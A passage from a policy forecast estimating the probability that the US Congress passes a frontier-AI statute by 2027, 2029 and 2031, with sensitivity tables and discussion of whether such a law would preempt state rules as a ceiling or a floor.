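This calculation treats the three routes as independent. They aren't, because the same senators could block all three, or the same deal could open all three. The total would fall to 15%, the chance of the most likely route, if the routes overlapped completely, and would be 34% if they never overlapped.

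Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Assumption | Middle value | Range tried | Chance of a statute by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A must-pass bill includes frontier duties | 15% | 5–25% | 22–39% |
| A disaster leads to a law in time | 20% | 10–40% | 27–37% |
| The Senate passes a separate bill | 35% | 20–55% | 27–35% |
| That bill survives final talks and the president | 65% | 40–90% | 27–34% |
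| A disaster happens | 40% | 20–60% | 27–33% |
| A committee approves a separate bill | 75% | 60–90% | 29–32% |

Divided government affects the odds mainly through the president's decision to sign or veto a bill. Even a much more hostile White House lowers the total probability by only about three percentage points, because the Senate would probably block the bill before the president could veto it, and a must-pass bill is harder to veto.

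Public opinion has little effect on the odds of a federal statute. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said its pre-election polling found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Hashim and colleagues describe a separate poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Public support should help a bill get a hearing and a committee vote, but those steps are already likely. It would matter far more if it changed the votes of Republican senators. Voters can also tell a pollster they support "AI safety" without choosing between a federal ceiling that state rules can't exceed and a federal floor that states can build on.

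The 2026 incidents already raised the middle estimates for committee approval and must-pass riders, so counting those incidents as the disaster too would use the same evidence twice.

### Estimates by date and kind of preemption

| Event | By 3 January 2027 | By 3 January 2029 | By 3 January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier-AI statute | About 1% (under 1 to 2%) | 30% (15–45%) | 50% (28–70%) |
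| First such statute has a ceiling | Under 1% | 15% (6–26%) | 25% (10–42%) |
| First such statute has a floor or no clause | Under 1% | 15% (6–26%) | 25% (10–42%) |
| Override of state AI laws without frontier duties | Under 1% | 2% (1–5%) | 5% (2–10%) |

The estimated chance of a federal frontier-AI statute by January 2027 is 1%. The current Congress has less than a month left, neither chamber is known to have passed a frontier-AI bill, and the negotiated defense bill has no division on AI. The 1% allows for a short clause that almost nobody has noticed or a sudden deal on a year-end bill.

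The estimated chance of a federal frontier-AI statute by January 2029 is 15% to 45%. Setting every assumption low gives about 10%, and setting every one high gives about 58%, but the range is narrower because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The even split between ceilings and floors is less certain than the total. A separate bill would probably need a ceiling to win enough Republican votes, so about two-thirds of the separate bills that pass should have one. Short riders and laws passed after a disaster are more likely to leave state law in place, which roughly evens the split. Ceilings here include partial ones, such as the FRONTIER Act's original ban on three kinds of state rules. A statute that overrode nearly all state AI law is much less likely.

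An override without federal duties is unlikely to pass while Democrats control both chambers. It would also be unusual, since Congress has typically replaced state laws with substantive federal rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie also reads Supreme Court precedent as requiring any override to include a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. The internet tax moratorium is an exception to both points. The estimate rises to 5% by 2031 because Republicans could regain Congress in 2028 and try another funding condition through reconciliation.

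If the following Congress also has a 30% chance of passing a statute, the odds of one by January 2031 are 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A new president will take office in January 2029, which could remove the veto problem or leave it in place. AI may be causing more trouble by then, which would raise the odds, but another failed Congress would suggest that the obstacles are worse than they look now. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the rate stays at 30%.

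These figures are well above what the rule of succession gives, which is 7% for one Congress and 12.5% for two. They are also somewhat above the last available crowd forecast for 2029, which was 25% on Metaculus in November 2025, even though that question also counted regulations and executive orders. The crowd made that forecast before Mythos, the July incident, the Democratic victories and the three current bills. If those events did little to change the odds, the chance of a statute by January 2029 is closer to 15%.

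The most important assumption is that leaders might accept frontier-AI duties in a must-pass bill. Congress's use of spending bills to pass aviation-safety and cyber-reporting rules supports this, but those rules didn't involve a fight over state law. The first test should be the next defense authorization, which the new committees will write in 2027. If its managers accept a narrow duty, such as a shutdown control or incident reporting, the 15% estimate for this route is too low. If they won't consider one even with Democrats in charge, the bottom of the range, 5%, would be more realistic, and the chance of any statute by January 2029 would fall to about 22%.
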